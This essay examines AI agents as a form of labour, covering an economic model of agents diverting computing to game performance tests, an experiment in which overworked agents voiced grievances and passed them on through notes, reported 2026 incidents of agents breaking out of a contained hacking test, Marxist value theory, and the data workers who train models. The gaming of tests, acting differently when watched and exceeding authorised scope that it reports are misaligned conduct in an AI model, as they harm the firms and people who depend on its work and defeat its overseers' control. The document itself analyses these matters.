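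In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (November 2026), Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, asks whether the market could provide some of the discipline that contracts can't. Pinter imagines firms that give computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent splits its capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as getting a high score on a performance test without doing the work the test is meant to measure. The firm's owner knows what the agent is like but can't enforce how it uses the capacity.

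The agent chooses how much to divert so as to make this sum as large as possible:

$$J = m(X)\,\Pi(A - b) + f(b)$$

- $A$ is the computing capacity that the firm hands over.
- $b$ is the part the agent diverts, which leaves $A - b$ for useful work.
- $\Pi$ is the firm's profit from the useful work, after it has paid its staff.
- $f(b)$ is the score from the unauthorised task. Each extra unit of diverted capacity adds less to it than the one before.
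- $X$ is the total capacity that all firms' agents divert.
- $m(X)$ is the share of profit that people can expect to keep, given the risk of a disaster that hits every firm.

The agent stops diverting when one more unit would reduce expected profit by as much as it would raise the score. Pinter includes profit in the sum, which assumes that the agent is already partly aligned. It might be because, for example, the firm's revenue pays for the agent's computing.

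Wages enter because people and useful AI work together in the model, so that each makes the other more productive. Suppose that agents at every insurer start diverting more capacity:

1. Each insurer has less useful AI for clerks to work with, so at the old wage it wants fewer clerks.
2. The number of clerks looking for work is fixed, so their wage falls until insurers hire them all.
3. Cheaper clerks make the remaining useful AI more profitable to run.
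4. The agents count profit, so they have more reason to put capacity back into useful work.

Rising wages, by contrast, lead agents to divert more. The effect of wages is small in Pinter's own illustration. If agents divert a tenth of their capacity, the profit on the next useful unit rises by about 8.8 per cent. Scarcity alone would raise it by 7.3 per cent with wages unchanged, and the 2 per cent fall in wages accounts for the rest. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, fear of unemployment keeps a clerk working, whereas in Pinter's a clerk's lower pay keeps a machine working and she gets nothing in return.

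The risk of a shared disaster weakens this restraint. Pinter defines the share of profit that people can expect to keep as

$$m(X) = 1 - q(X) + \rho\, q(X)$$

where $q(X)$ is the chance of the disaster, which grows as agents divert more, and $\rho$ is the fraction of income left if it happens. Pinter has in mind cases where one firm's agents attack systems that others use, or where a failure spreads through systems that many firms share. The disaster would cut the insurer's profit, but the agent's test score would still stand. An agent that expects others to divert a lot therefore gives profit less weight, and diverts more itself.

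These expectations can be self-fulfilling. In one example, the same economy can settle with agents diverting either about 3 per cent or about 87 per cent of their capacity. That example assumes a disaster would leave people with 1 per cent of their income, so it shows what is possible rather than likely. If the disaster reduced the value of the agent's score as much as it reduced profit, the feedback would disappear.

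In Pinter's model, firms can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder to score well without doing the work. More checking reduces diversion, but when every firm checks more, useful output rises, wages go up and some of the benefit disappears. Without the shared risk, firms would buy slightly too much checking. This is in tension with the prediction by Catalini and colleagues that competition will lead firms to check too little. Pinter's clearest advice is for all firms to shift a little spending from computing capacity to verification, which makes people better off in his model even where extra checking alone might not.

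If a single controller directs the agents of many firms, it considers that more useful AI would bid up the wages all those firms pay. This gives it a reason to hold back useful work. Labour economists describe a similar incentive for a dominant employer in a small town to limit hiring. The controller would also give more weight to the shared risk, so overall diversion could rise or fall.

Pinter based the paper's estimates of expected diversion on answers from four AI models, one each from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok families. He asked them how agents would behave in an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms and collected three answers from each, but couldn't verify the models' exact versions. Their central answers imply that agents divert between 1 and 7 per cent of capacity and that the chance of a shared disaster is between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent. The models also supplied 36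 other scenarios, two of which put the chance of a shared disaster at about 68 and 83 per cent.

This method has a similar weakness to estimating absenteeism by asking the staff. Pinter calls the exercise exploratory and says that the low level of diversion is largely an input to his calculation. He thinks the natural next step is to measure how much capacity real agents divert and how they respond to prices. Until someone does this, there is little reason to believe that a claims agent responds to clerks' wages.

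### An experiment with overworked agents

Whether working conditions change how an agent behaves is easier to test. Hall, Imas and Nguyen (2026), in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, ran 3,680 sessions with three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They told each agent that it was "Worker C" in a team of four and had it summarise a technical document according to a strict set of criteria. They varied four conditions independently:

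- **The work.** Half the agents got quick acceptance and clear feedback. The others had to revise adequate work five or six times, and were told only that it still didn't fully meet the criteria.
- **The pay.** After the task, agents learned that the team's credits had been shared equally, by performance, by the toss of a coin, or in favour of a system operated by a human.
- **The manager.** Half dealt with a respectful manager and half with a curt one.
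- **The stakes.** Half heard that low performers might be "shut down and replaced".

Each agent then answered a political questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 7. After the repetitive work, all three models expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system, by about 2 to 5 per cent along the scale. The largest shift was on the statement that society needs radical restructuring. Only Sonnet also expressed noticeably more support for redistribution and labour unions. The researchers also had the agents write tweets and opinion pieces, in which "unionize" and "hierarchy" were the words most typical of the repetitive condition. Neither pay nor the way the manager treated the agents made a large difference.

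The largest effect size was 0.6, again for Sonnet. An effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the usual spread of answers within a group, and researchers conventionally call 0.6 medium to large. A shift of 5 per cent is about a third of a point on the scale. If the largest shift and the largest effect size belong together, Sonnet's answers normally varied by only about half a point, and this consistency is partly why a small change looks large.

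Many clerks would mind unfair pay more than tedious revisions, so it is odd that pay had so little effect on the agents. This may be because they had no use for credits, or because a language model responds to the text it is given, and six rounds of pointless rejection take up far more of that text than a line about how credits were divided.

An agent normally starts each session with no memory of the last, so a change of attitude should disappear when the session ends. But companies increasingly let agents write notes for later sessions so that they can improve at a job. In a follow-up of 320 sessions, Hall, Imas and Nguyen asked agents to write a note for a future instance of themselves, then gave the notes to new agents doing the easy version of the work. On average, the new agents' answers also shifted if the note came from an agent that had done the repetitive version. The notes rarely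 mentioned politics. One written by Gemini included a complaint about having no voice, followed by advice to "simply execute the task as given".

Hall, Imas and Nguyen accept that the agents may have been playing a role, and don't claim that they were conscious or had political convictions. The agents' training text contains many complaints about thankless jobs, so a conversation that resembles such a job could lead an agent to write similar complaints. The computer scientist Subhamoy Maitra made the same point in The Wire. He argued that a model trained heavily on management literature might praise productivity instead, and that a chatbot that criticises exploitation no more believes in Marxism than a calculator believes in arithmetic. He also noted that the study had not yet appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

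The role-play explanation is very probably correct, but it doesn't make the result harmless to an employer. Hall, Imas and Nguyen give the example of an agent that approves or denies insurance claims. If a morning of pointless corrections put it into the role of a resentful employee, it might decide the afternoon's claims differently, which could affect whether a householder gets paid. Nobody has shown that this happens, because the study measured what agents said and not how well they worked. The researchers plan to look for shirking and sabotage next, and they warn against drawing broad conclusions from one early study of models that differed from one another. Some of the agents' writing suggested that they recognised the situation as a test, which makes it harder to know how they would behave at work, just as supervisors find it hard to judge people who work differently when watched.

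### Agents out of bounds in 2026

Stronger evidence about compliance comes from agents that acted without authorisation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skills that was supposed to be contained. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, concluded in its August report, *Brief independent investigation*, that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. In September, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

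In one sense, the indeterminacy of labour also applies to machines. A company that runs an agent for a month is in much the same position as Braverman's employer with a clerk. How much useful work it gets depends on similar things, such as how the agent was trained, what equipment it has and who is watching. Owners therefore do not get rid of this uncertainty by replacing workers with machines.

However, the behaviour looks very little like resistance. Ford's workers at Wixom quit because they had had enough of the job, whereas OpenAI's agents appear to have pursued the test far beyond the limits the company had set. The nearest human equivalent is probably an employee who will do anything to hit a target, usually because the employer pays for hitting it. The July incident is therefore closer to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example of a robot whose reward left something out than to a go-slow.

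This difference affects how an owner can respond. General Motors could have ended the trouble at Lordstown by giving the strikers the slower line they wanted. A model that goes beyond its authorised scope makes no demand that its owner could meet, so the owner can only retrain it, restrict what it can reach or keep it off the market.

OpenAI's decision to shelve the model fits the labour-control argument reasonably well. A company that sells work can't easily sell an agent that does something else, so it will hold the agent back until it complies. But a company worried about another break-in would have done the same. The decision shows how much compliance matters to a model owner, but not whether it matters because customers will pay for it or because a model that doesn't comply is dangerous.

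### Alignment that refuses orders

Safety researchers object that the argument confuses alignment with obedience. A widely used definition, which Kaltenpoth and Müller adopt, requires a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, and harmlessness includes refusing dangerous requests. They give the example of a request for bomb-making instructions, which a perfectly obedient model would supply. Few employers have ever trained staff to disobey, but AI companies put considerable effort into teaching models when to refuse.

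Researchers who fear that people could lose control of powerful AI systems can also reply that such a failure would harm the clerks as well as the insurer's shareholders, so workers have an interest in preventing it whoever owns the models. In Pinter's model, a clerk who idles gets a rest while her employer loses, but nobody gets a rest when an agent diverts capacity. Wages are a fixed share of output, so they fall along with profits. In the example with two possible outcomes, moving from 3 to 87 per cent diversion would cut wages by about a third before any disaster. The disaster would then take the same fraction of income from workers and owners.

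Wages can fall even when agents behave better. In another of Pinter's examples, also with illustrative figures, AI becomes able to do more of the tasks, and the share needing human labour drops from 65 to 55 per cent. Agents then divert 6.6 per cent of their capacity instead of 11.4, and output rises by about 5 per cent, but wages fall by about 11 per cent. A clerk could therefore sensibly want AI systems under control and still object to what their owners use them for.

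Dai's objection to intent alignment also applies here. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, defined intent alignment as an AI trying to do what a human wants it to do. This definition assumes that the human's intention is known and undisputed, and it gives no protection against a person with bad intentions. Dai acknowledges that many people who worry about AI catastrophes share her doubts about the companies' focus on products, so the disagreement isn't simply between supporters of labour and safety researchers.

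Someone still has to choose which orders a model is trained to refuse. The methods that teach it to refuse requests about bombs could also teach it to refuse to process an insurer's claims while the clerks are on strike. Insurers will happily buy a model with the first restriction, but they seem very unlikely to buy one with the second.

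## Whether an AI system can be a worker in Marx's sense

Marx held that only wage workers produce surplus value, the value they create beyond the value of their wages, and that surplus value is the source of profit. If he was right, and AI systems are machines like any others, an economy run entirely on compliant digital labour would have no workers to discipline, but it would also produce no surplus value for its owners. Marxists disagree about whether a sufficiently capable AI system would be an exception.

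### Where profit comes from in *Capital*

Marx measured the value of a product by the labour time normally needed to make it. A bakery is a better example than an insurer, because Marx thought that clerks who handle payments only win their employer a share of surplus value produced elsewhere. Suppose the bakery buys an oven for $40,000 and uses it for ten years. The oven transfers $4,000 of value to the bread each year, for a total of $40,000, exactly what it cost. Flour transfers all its value at once. Marx called spending on equipment and materials like these constant capital.

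Marx called spending on wages variable capital because what the employer gets back can vary. The value of a baker's labour power is the labour time it takes to produce the food, housing and other things her wage buys, but this doesn't determine how long she works. If she adds value equal to her day's wage in four hours and her shift lasts eight, the employer gets the other four hours of work for nothing.

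The rate of profit compares surplus value, $s$, with everything the employer has spent, which is constant capital, $c$, plus variable capital, $v$:

$$\text{rate of profit} = \frac{s}{c + v}$$

In thousands of dollars, with bakers who always work half the day for their employer:

| | Constant capital | Wages | Surplus value | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 80 | 20 | 20 | 20% |
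| After automation | 90 | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| No workers | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Owners automate anyway because the first to do so makes more profit. Say the old bakery spends $100,000 to make 120,000 loaves and sells them at a dollar each, for a profit of $20,000. New equipment makes 132,000 loaves for the same outlay. While rivals still use the old equipment, the price stays near a dollar and the owner makes $32,000. Once the rivals have the new equipment too, the price falls to about 83 cents, revenue to $110,000 and profit to $10,000.

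Marx listed several forces that slow this decline. For example, cheaper bread lowers the wage needed to support a baker. If wages fell from 10 to 5 and surplus value rose from 10 to 15, the rate of profit would be about 16 per cent. But surplus value can't exceed the 20 that the bakers add in total, and a bakery without bakers produces none.

Even many Marxists doubt that the rate of profit has to fall in this way. The economist Nobuo Okishio proved in 1961 that if firms adopt only methods that cut their costs at current prices, and real wages don't rise, competition leaves the general rate of profit no lower than before. Marx's separate claim about the last row of the table depends on whether the machines add no new value.

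### A taxi driver in a box

Ian Wright, in *Why Machines Don't Create Value* (2021), defends Marx with a thought experiment that at first seems to refute him. A taxi driver works inside a box, and passengers can talk to the driver and pay but can't see who is inside. The company then replaces the driver with a robot that drives identically and costs the same as the driver's wage. Profit doesn't change, so the robot appears to create as much surplus value as the driver did.

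Wright finds the usual Marxist replies inadequate. He argues that the first, that value is a relation between people, only restates the theory. The second, that people can strike, fails because machines also stop when they break down, and a stoppage explains why value is sometimes not produced rather than who produces it. If he is right about strikes, an AI agent's inability to strike is irrelevant to whether it creates value.

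His own reply is that Marx wanted to explain changes in profit. Profits rise when people work longer or harder, or find better methods that make the goods workers live on cheaper. He therefore runs the experiment for longer, with one company using robots and a rival using people. When customers begin to want restaurant meals delivered, the human drivers notice and take the work, while the robots keep carrying passengers. In his terms, people have "universal causal powers" and each machine has only particular ones.

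This defence assumes that surplus value comes from the ability to change how work is done, and that only people have this ability. Wright accepts that the second assumption may not stay true. A machine that noticed the demand for deliveries would be "hybrid capital", able to create surplus value until a better machine made it obsolete.

There is already some evidence on the second premise. In spring 2025, Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the agent took up a suggestion to offer pre-orders of unusual goods. But when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. The shop lost money. Anthropic reported better results with newer models that December, so a defence of Marx that relies on machines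 failing to spot opportunities could soon be out of date.

Ross (2023), in *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, disputes the first premise. He can't find it in Marx, and thinks it confuses an increase in output with an increase in profit. He gives the example of Albert Einstein, who worked out special relativity in his spare time while employed at a patent office. Ross says this made Einstein a tremendous source of profit on Wright's account, whereas on Marx's only his paid hours at the office counted. The example is odd because a state patent office doesn't make profits, but the distinction is sound, since a discovery can enrich the whole world without earning the discoverer's employer anything.

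### Robots that build robots

Ross argues that machines create no surplus value because firms make and sell them as commodities. If a robot produces goods worth more over its lifetime than it cost, investors will buy more robots, and the extra output will push down the price of the goods until they are worth no more than the robot. The same process doesn't raise a baker's wage to the full value of what she adds, because she has nothing to sell except her labour power and bakery owners can make her accept less.

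A mainstream economist would say that the argument goes too far, because investors stop buying robots once robots earn no more than other investments, and that return may still be well above zero.

Ross tests his argument further by imagining a robot that can reproduce itself. It works ten hours a day, spending four on its own upkeep and replacement and six on making a widget. He concludes that under perfect competition the widget's price falls to zero, because the robot costs nothing to replace. The owner has a surplus of widgets but can't sell them at a profit.

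But the owner could have spent those six hours building more robots. Making a widget means giving up part of a robot, so nobody would give a widget away for nothing unless robots were so plentiful that no one wanted another. The Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev made a related point in 1898, when he imagined machines producing machines without human labour and showed that their owners could still earn a profit. For example, if 100 robots build 110 before they wear out, the owner ends up with 10 per cent more robots.

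Ross would call the extra ten robots a surplus product rather than surplus value, and in Marx's vocabulary he would be right. But his conclusion then matters much less to an owner. The owner of 110 robots has plenty, even though the last row of the table seemed to show that full automation would leave owners with nothing.

### Capitalism without people

In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do more or less any work people can, could function as labour power. They hold that Marx assumed labour power was human without showing that it had to be. Khreiche (2020), in *Book Review*, describes how they use research on animals to question the line Marx drew around human beings. They also cite AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as evidence that creativity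 isn't distinctly human. Their other premise is that capital needs labour power for what it can do, whatever it is made of. It follows that capital could employ AGI instead of people, who might become, in the book's words, "outdated hardware".

Kjøsen first took up the subject in a 2013 paper, *Do Androids Dream of Surplus Value?* Socialist Studies' *The Night Shift* praises the paper's claim that even sophisticated robots are dead labour, Marx's term for past work stored in a machine. The book treats this as less certain. Dyer-Witheford told interviewer Brian Justie in *The Rise of AI-Capitalism* that AI research raises the possibility that Marx's border between living and dead labour collapses.

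The best objection to counting an AI system as a worker is that being able to work does not give it labour power to sell. Marx's wage worker owns her capacity to work and hires it out. If a company holds an AGI's weights, the company sells the AGI's capacity to work and keeps the money, and the AGI is a very capable machine. Making it anything else would take a change in law or custom, and improving its abilities would not bring that about.

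Capitalism without people also raises the question of who would buy the goods. In 1905 the economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky argued that firms could sell machines to other firms that used them to make more machines, and that the economy could go on growing even if only one worker remained. Rosa Luxemburg thought such an economy absurd, since it would produce more and more for nobody's benefit. It would be absurd to any human being in it, but that doesn't prove it couldn't happen.

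Jeff Noonan objects to a broader project that Kjøsen and Steinhoff favour, which would join Marxism to transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology. According to the summary of his view in New Proposals (2021), Marxism aims to end the oppression of class society, while transhumanism aims to overcome the limits of organic life. This argument concerns Marxism's purpose, so someone could accept it and still think that capital might one day do without people.

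Dyer-Witheford's forecast for human workers depends much less on AGI. He told Justie that he expects capital to marginalise its human workforce gradually, over centuries, and that the issue is perhaps "not so much joblessness as powerlessness". Employers could weaken workers this way with ordinary automation, even if no machine ever counts as a worker.

### Tool, slave or wage worker

Anthropic's shop is a hard case for any of these theories, because the agent did the work of a business owner as well as a shop assistant. It chose the stock, set prices, bargained with customers and could ask Andon Labs' staff to refill the shelves for an hourly fee.

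The agent can be called a tool simply because someone else set its purpose and owned the results. Anthropic and Andon Labs told it to make a profit, and it lost nothing of its own when the shop failed to make one. This description fits well legally, but it fits less well with what the agent did, which included telling people to refill shelves, something tools don't usually do. Marx observed in the third volume of *Capital* that owners can hire managers to supervise for them, and that part of a manager's job is to control workers. An agent that runs a business does that job, so the people it directs may see it more as a boss than as a fellow worker.

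A slave is a person whom someone else owns. The agent meets the condition of ownership, since the company that holds its weights can copy, retrain or delete it. Renting it out also resembles how slaveholders in the American South hired out enslaved people and kept the fee. But slavery also overrides the will of someone who would otherwise live differently, and it is far from clear that the agent has such a will.

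Villarreal (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Universal Machines, and Killing Bourgeois Dreams*, expects capitalists to want general-purpose machines that are in effect "perfect slaves". He takes his test for such machines from *Classical Econophysics* (2009), which Ian Wright co-wrote. To replace human labour in general, robots would have to understand their surroundings, share a language, plan collective tasks and deal with people "as equivalents, if not as equals". Workers need much the same abilities to form a union. Villarreal therefore predicts that owners will hold back the machines' self-awareness and creativity, even though this makes them worse at their jobs. If owners succeed, the machines will be more obedient and there will be less reason to call them slaves.

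Ross says that a slave produces no surplus value, whatever the slave's abilities. Marx was less consistent. In the first volume of *Capital*, he wrote that once American plantations were exporting cotton to the world market, their aim became the production of surplus value itself. Marxists who accept that passage can't rule out an AI system as a producer of surplus value merely because somebody owns it.

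For Marx, a wage worker is free in two senses. She owns her labour power and can sell it to whomever she likes, and she is also "free" of any land, tools or money that would let her live without selling it. The shop's agent was free in neither sense, because it couldn't sign a contract or leave for a rival shop, and it had no bills of its own forcing it to look for work.

A law could conceivably change this by letting an AI agent own its weights, hold a bank account and pay for its own computing. The agent might face deletion if it ran out of money, so it would have both something to sell and a pressing reason to sell it. It would also need to be free to turn down an offer, and a developer could remove that freedom in advance by training it never to want to refuse. Marx's wage worker can quit, even if only to work for another employer. An AI system that met all his conditions could quit too,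 so it would no longer be the compliant labour that these owners are said to want.

### If labour is not the source of value

Most economists reject the labour theory of value. They explain prices by scarcity and by what buyers will pay, and treat labour as one scarce thing among many. Wright concedes part of their case by saying that one could do Marx's accounts with any basic input and speak of surplus oil value or surplus corn value. On the mainstream view, ovens earn a return because they are useful and scarce, and because someone put off spending to buy them, so a bakery can still make a profit without any bakers.

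AI is then a form of capital that substitutes for labour, and the dispute is over how income is divided. Pascual Restrepo works out an extreme case in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), in which computers can do all economically valuable work and computing power keeps growing. He concludes that computers eventually do everything that growth depends on, though people may keep some other work. A simplified version of the economy he ends up with is

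$$Y = Q + aL$$

where $Y$ is output in dollars, $Q$ is the number of units of computing at work, $L$ is the number of workers, and $a$ is the computing needed to do one worker's job. Each unit of computing adds a dollar. Nobody will pay a worker more than the computing that could replace her, so her wage is $a$.

Suppose there are ten workers and $a$ is 20. With 200 units of computing, output is 400 and wages make up half of it. With 19,800 units, output is 20,000 and wages make up 1 per cent. Each worker earns 20 in both cases, but if all ten stopped work, output would fall by half in the first case and by only 1 per cent in the second.

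Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh are less certain about wages in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). Wages can rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex to automate, but they collapse if machines can eventually do everything. They may start falling before then if automation advances faster than firms build up capital. None of these outcomes depends on whether the machines create value in Marx's sense. Most people's income would depend on whether they owned some of the capital, or could tax or bargain with those who did.

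The two traditions can agree about particular payments. Ross considers a capitalist who has a monopoly on a robot and charges as much as it would cost to make the same product without one. He says the monopolist takes this extra profit from competitors. A mainstream economist would call it rent, but would expect the company to get the same money. An AI company's profits cannot settle the argument about value, because Marx also expected the first owner of a better machine to do well. A real test would have to measure the general rate of profit in an economy with almost no paid work, and no such economy exists.

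### Servants who want to serve

Whether it would be wrong to create an AI system that is happy to serve is a separate question from whether it creates value. Steve Petersen's *Designing People to Serve* (2012) argues that it could be permissible to make artificial persons who want to do our chores. Unlike a human slave, whose plans the slaveholder thwarts, a robot designed to love doing laundry never had any other plans. Humans don't choose their basic desires either, since these come from genes and upbringing, and we don't usually think that someone who loves gardening because her parents did is unfree. If the robot enjoys its work, Petersen finds it hard to say whom its designer has wronged.

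Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza object to Petersen's view in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020). They imagine a conscious AI system designed to want to fly into the Sun to collect scientific data, and it dies there happily. They think its designers have done something wrong even though it consents, because they gave it too little regard for its own life. In their view, an AI system whose interests matter as much as a person's should be able to appreciate its own worth and to consider values other than those its designers gave it. A defender of Petersen could reply that self-respecting people also devote their lives to others. This is a good reply for an AI system designed to want to do laundry, but a much weaker one for a system designed to want to fly into the Sun.

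Both sides are arguing about systems with moral status, meaning that their interests count for their own sake. Many philosophers tie this status to consciousness or the ability to suffer. Producing surplus value is a poor guide to moral status, since an enslaved household servant produces nothing for sale, and so no surplus value, yet is plainly wronged. If Wright's concession is correct, a machine that felt nothing might also produce surplus value without being wronged.

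A language model's statements are not a reliable guide either. Villarreal calls these models "subjects" because they take on the identity a prompt gives them, but says they lack consciousness. The agents that voiced grievances after repetitive work could have done so without experiencing tedium. If a future system did have moral status, a company that followed Schwitzgebel and Garza's advice would have to leave it free to decide that it didn't want the job.

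## The people whose work trains the models, and how they resist

Companies depend on people to make AI systems compliant. An insurer's AI agent answers an angry customer politely partly because paid workers read other angry letters and chose between possible replies. Kirk argues in *The Fetish of Autonomy* that current AI systems function only by exploiting human labour, much of it hidden and badly paid, and that companies profit from crediting the machine with the workers' intelligence.

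### The path of one rating

Suppose a rater in Nairobi is comparing two draft replies to a customer's letter about a burst pipe. Reply A is a little stiff but explains how to appeal if the insurer rejects the claim. Reply B is shorter and warmer but leaves the appeal out. She thinks A would help the customer more, but she picks B because the client's instructions favour warmth and brevity, she has only a few minutes, and the platform lowers her quality score if she often disagrees with other raters.

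The client uses the rater's choice between two replies, A and B, to train the reward model, which scores answers in RLHF. A less expected choice shifts the scores more. If the reward model gave her choice a probability of $P$, standard training raises the chosen reply's score relative to the other's in proportion to $1 - P$. If the replies start with equal scores, $1 - P$ is 0.5. If the reward model gave B an 88 per cent chance of being chosen, a vote for B counts for 0.12 and a vote for A counts for 0.88 in the other direction. A dissenting rater therefore has more influence than one who agrees, but not enough to outweigh thousands of colleagues with the same instructions.

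The language model then learns to write letters like B. The raters' choices have already made the insurer's agent likely not to mention appeals, so the insurer may never have to instruct it not to. The rater helped to produce this result by following her instructions, even though she disagreed with it.

### Six cents a passage, or $150 an hour

The best-known wage figures are several years old. Ajunwa (2025), in *AI and Captured Capital*, recounts a January 2023 report in *Time* that Kenyan workers had earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling text for OpenAI. They worked for Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company, and marked passages as racist, sexist or otherwise harmful to help train ChatGPT not to produce similar text. Some of the passages described murder, sexual abuse and suicide. Workers told *Time* they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the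 number at 70. At 200 passages a shift, the lowest wage works out at about six cents a passage. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 per hour of work, which Sama said also had to cover its other costs.

Reports from 2025 describe a much wider range of pay. In September, *The Guardian* reported that GlobalLogic, a contractor for Google, started its general raters in the United States at $16 an hour and those with specialist knowledge at $21. One rater said that the time allowed per task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15. In April, the newspaper had reported that moderators in Ghana who checked Meta's content for a contractor had a base wage of about £64 a month, which bonuses could raise to about £243.

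Experts earn far more. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying former investment bankers $150 an hour to build financial models and write instructions for its systems. A banker earned as much in one hour as the worst-paid Kenyan labeller had in 114 hours. Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to train AI models, said around the same time that its contractors averaged more than $85 an hour. But in November 2025 it ended a project for Meta on which thousands of people earned $21 an hour and, according to press reports, invited them to join a similar one at $16.

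### How far AI feedback has replaced raters

AI can now do some of the rating itself. In 2023, Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google compared models trained on human preferences with models trained on an AI's preferences. On a summarising task, people preferred the human-trained models' answers to an ordinary model's 73 per cent of the time, and the AI-trained models' answers 71 per cent of the time. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. For mathematics and programming, companies often need no rater at all. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, to reason largely by automatically checking whether its answers were correct and its programs passed their tests.

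General raters have already lost work. In September 2025 Elon Musk's xAI dismissed about 500 general "tutors" who had labelled data for its chatbot, and said it would employ ten times as many specialists. That month WIRED saw internal GlobalLogic documents indicating that the company was using its raters to train a system that would rate answers without them. AI companies don't publish how many of their ratings come from people, so outsiders can't tell what share is automated. Companies seem to automate routine comparisons first and the rating of answers that few people can judge last.

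This weakens Kirk's claim that AI systems function only by exploiting workers, at least if he means today's workers, but the claim is stronger for past work. A model that rates answers learned to do so from text people wrote and often from judgements raters sold. Kirk counts all of this as dead labour, and he allows that AI might one day do the hidden work too. A rater who sold a judgement in 2022 can't withdraw it now, even if many models have since learned from it.

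### General intellect and captured capital

In notebooks from 1857 and 1858, later published as the *Grundrisse*, Marx considered how knowledge passes from workers into machines. He wrote that general social knowledge, which he called the "general intellect", had become a direct force of production. What a society can produce then depends more on its science and shared know-how than on how long people work. Marx thought this would eventually make working hours a useless measure of wealth and so undermine an economy based on buying and selling them.

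His successors disagree about where the general intellect is. Pasquinelli traces the idea to the economist William Thompson, who warned in 1824 that knowledge could become detached from workers and turned against them. The Italian philosopher Paolo Virno thought that it lived mainly in people's ability to talk, learn and cooperate, and so could never pass entirely into machines. Language models make Virno's position harder to defend, because they learn from what people wrote while doing those things. But a company that owns a model's weights doesn't own the knowledge. A clerk who once explained a policy exclusion on a public forum can still explain it, and several competing companies may have trained models on her post, though she may find that nobody will pay her for the explanation any more.

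Ajunwa examines the same transfer from a legal perspective, within a single firm. She uses the term "captured capital" for the data that employers extract from workers, with or without their knowledge, under the terms of their employment. She calls it captured because employers obtain it with some coercion, and capital because they can profit from it, such as by building technology that replaces the workers or by selling the data to brokers. One of her examples is a collection of emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. Researchers widely used the collection to train language systems, including predecessors of today's chatbots. Enron's employees had written the emails as part of their jobs and earned nothing from this use.

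Her case for workers' ownership starts from John Locke's view that people own what they create by their labour. She finds this insufficient because it would require putting a price on each person's contribution, when data gets its value from being combined. She also relies on California's privacy law, which gives employees the right to see their personal data, correct or delete it, and stop its sale. Her case also draws on the legal scholar Matthew Bodie's proposal to treat employers as fiduciaries, who would have to handle workers' data in the workers' interest.

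The obvious legal objection is the American doctrine of work for hire, under which an employer is the author of whatever employees write as part of the job. Ajunwa replies that this covers finished products, not the process of making them. Her reply is more convincing for mouse movements than for emails, which are finished once they are sent. Even for mouse movements, showing that the employer doesn't own the record doesn't show that the worker does, because it may legally belong to nobody. Her argument for letting workers control the data is stronger, since legislators can grant control without settling who owns it.

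Contractors can also hand over work that belongs to someone else. *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI, through a company called Handshake AI, asked contractors to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs after removing anything confidential. Under the work-for-hire doctrine, many of those files would belong to a former employer, who might reasonably object.

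Ajunwa proposes three remedies. Workers could hold a stake in the gains from automation, license their data to firms, or receive a guaranteed income from a fund that automating firms pay into. Licensing looks weakest for an ordinary clerk, because an employer could make it a condition of the job. The fund would help even people whose contribution nobody could measure.

### Meta records its own staff

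In April 2026 Meta began installing software called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI) on the computers of its employees in the United States. It captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots in a list of approved applications and websites. Meta wanted to train agents that could operate a computer, and said its models needed real examples of people clicking buttons and navigating dropdown menus. A memo told staff that they could help just by doing their daily work. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them.

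Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that when an employee asked how to opt out, Bosworth said nobody could on a work laptop. Meta promised safeguards for sensitive material and said it wouldn't use the data in performance reviews. It exempted its European staff, whom privacy and employment laws protect from such tracking. In the same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 10 per cent of its workforce, so employees had good reason to wonder how many of them would be needed to review the agents' work.

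On 12 May, flyers appeared in several of Meta's American offices, in meeting rooms, on vending machines and on top of toilet paper dispensers. The flyers read "Don't want to work at the Employee Data Extraction Factory?", according to RTÉ's *Meta employees launch protest against mouse-tracking tech at US offices*. They directed staff to a petition and cited the National Labor Relations Act, the American law that protects workers who organise to improve their conditions. Meta was due to lay off some 8,000 of its 78,865 employees eight days later, according to The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026).

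Meta also moved roughly 7,000 people into new AI teams (Quartz, 2026). Some of them said the work included labelling data, which Meta had usually left to contractors. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that one of them asked on an internal chat to swap places with a colleague who was being laid off.

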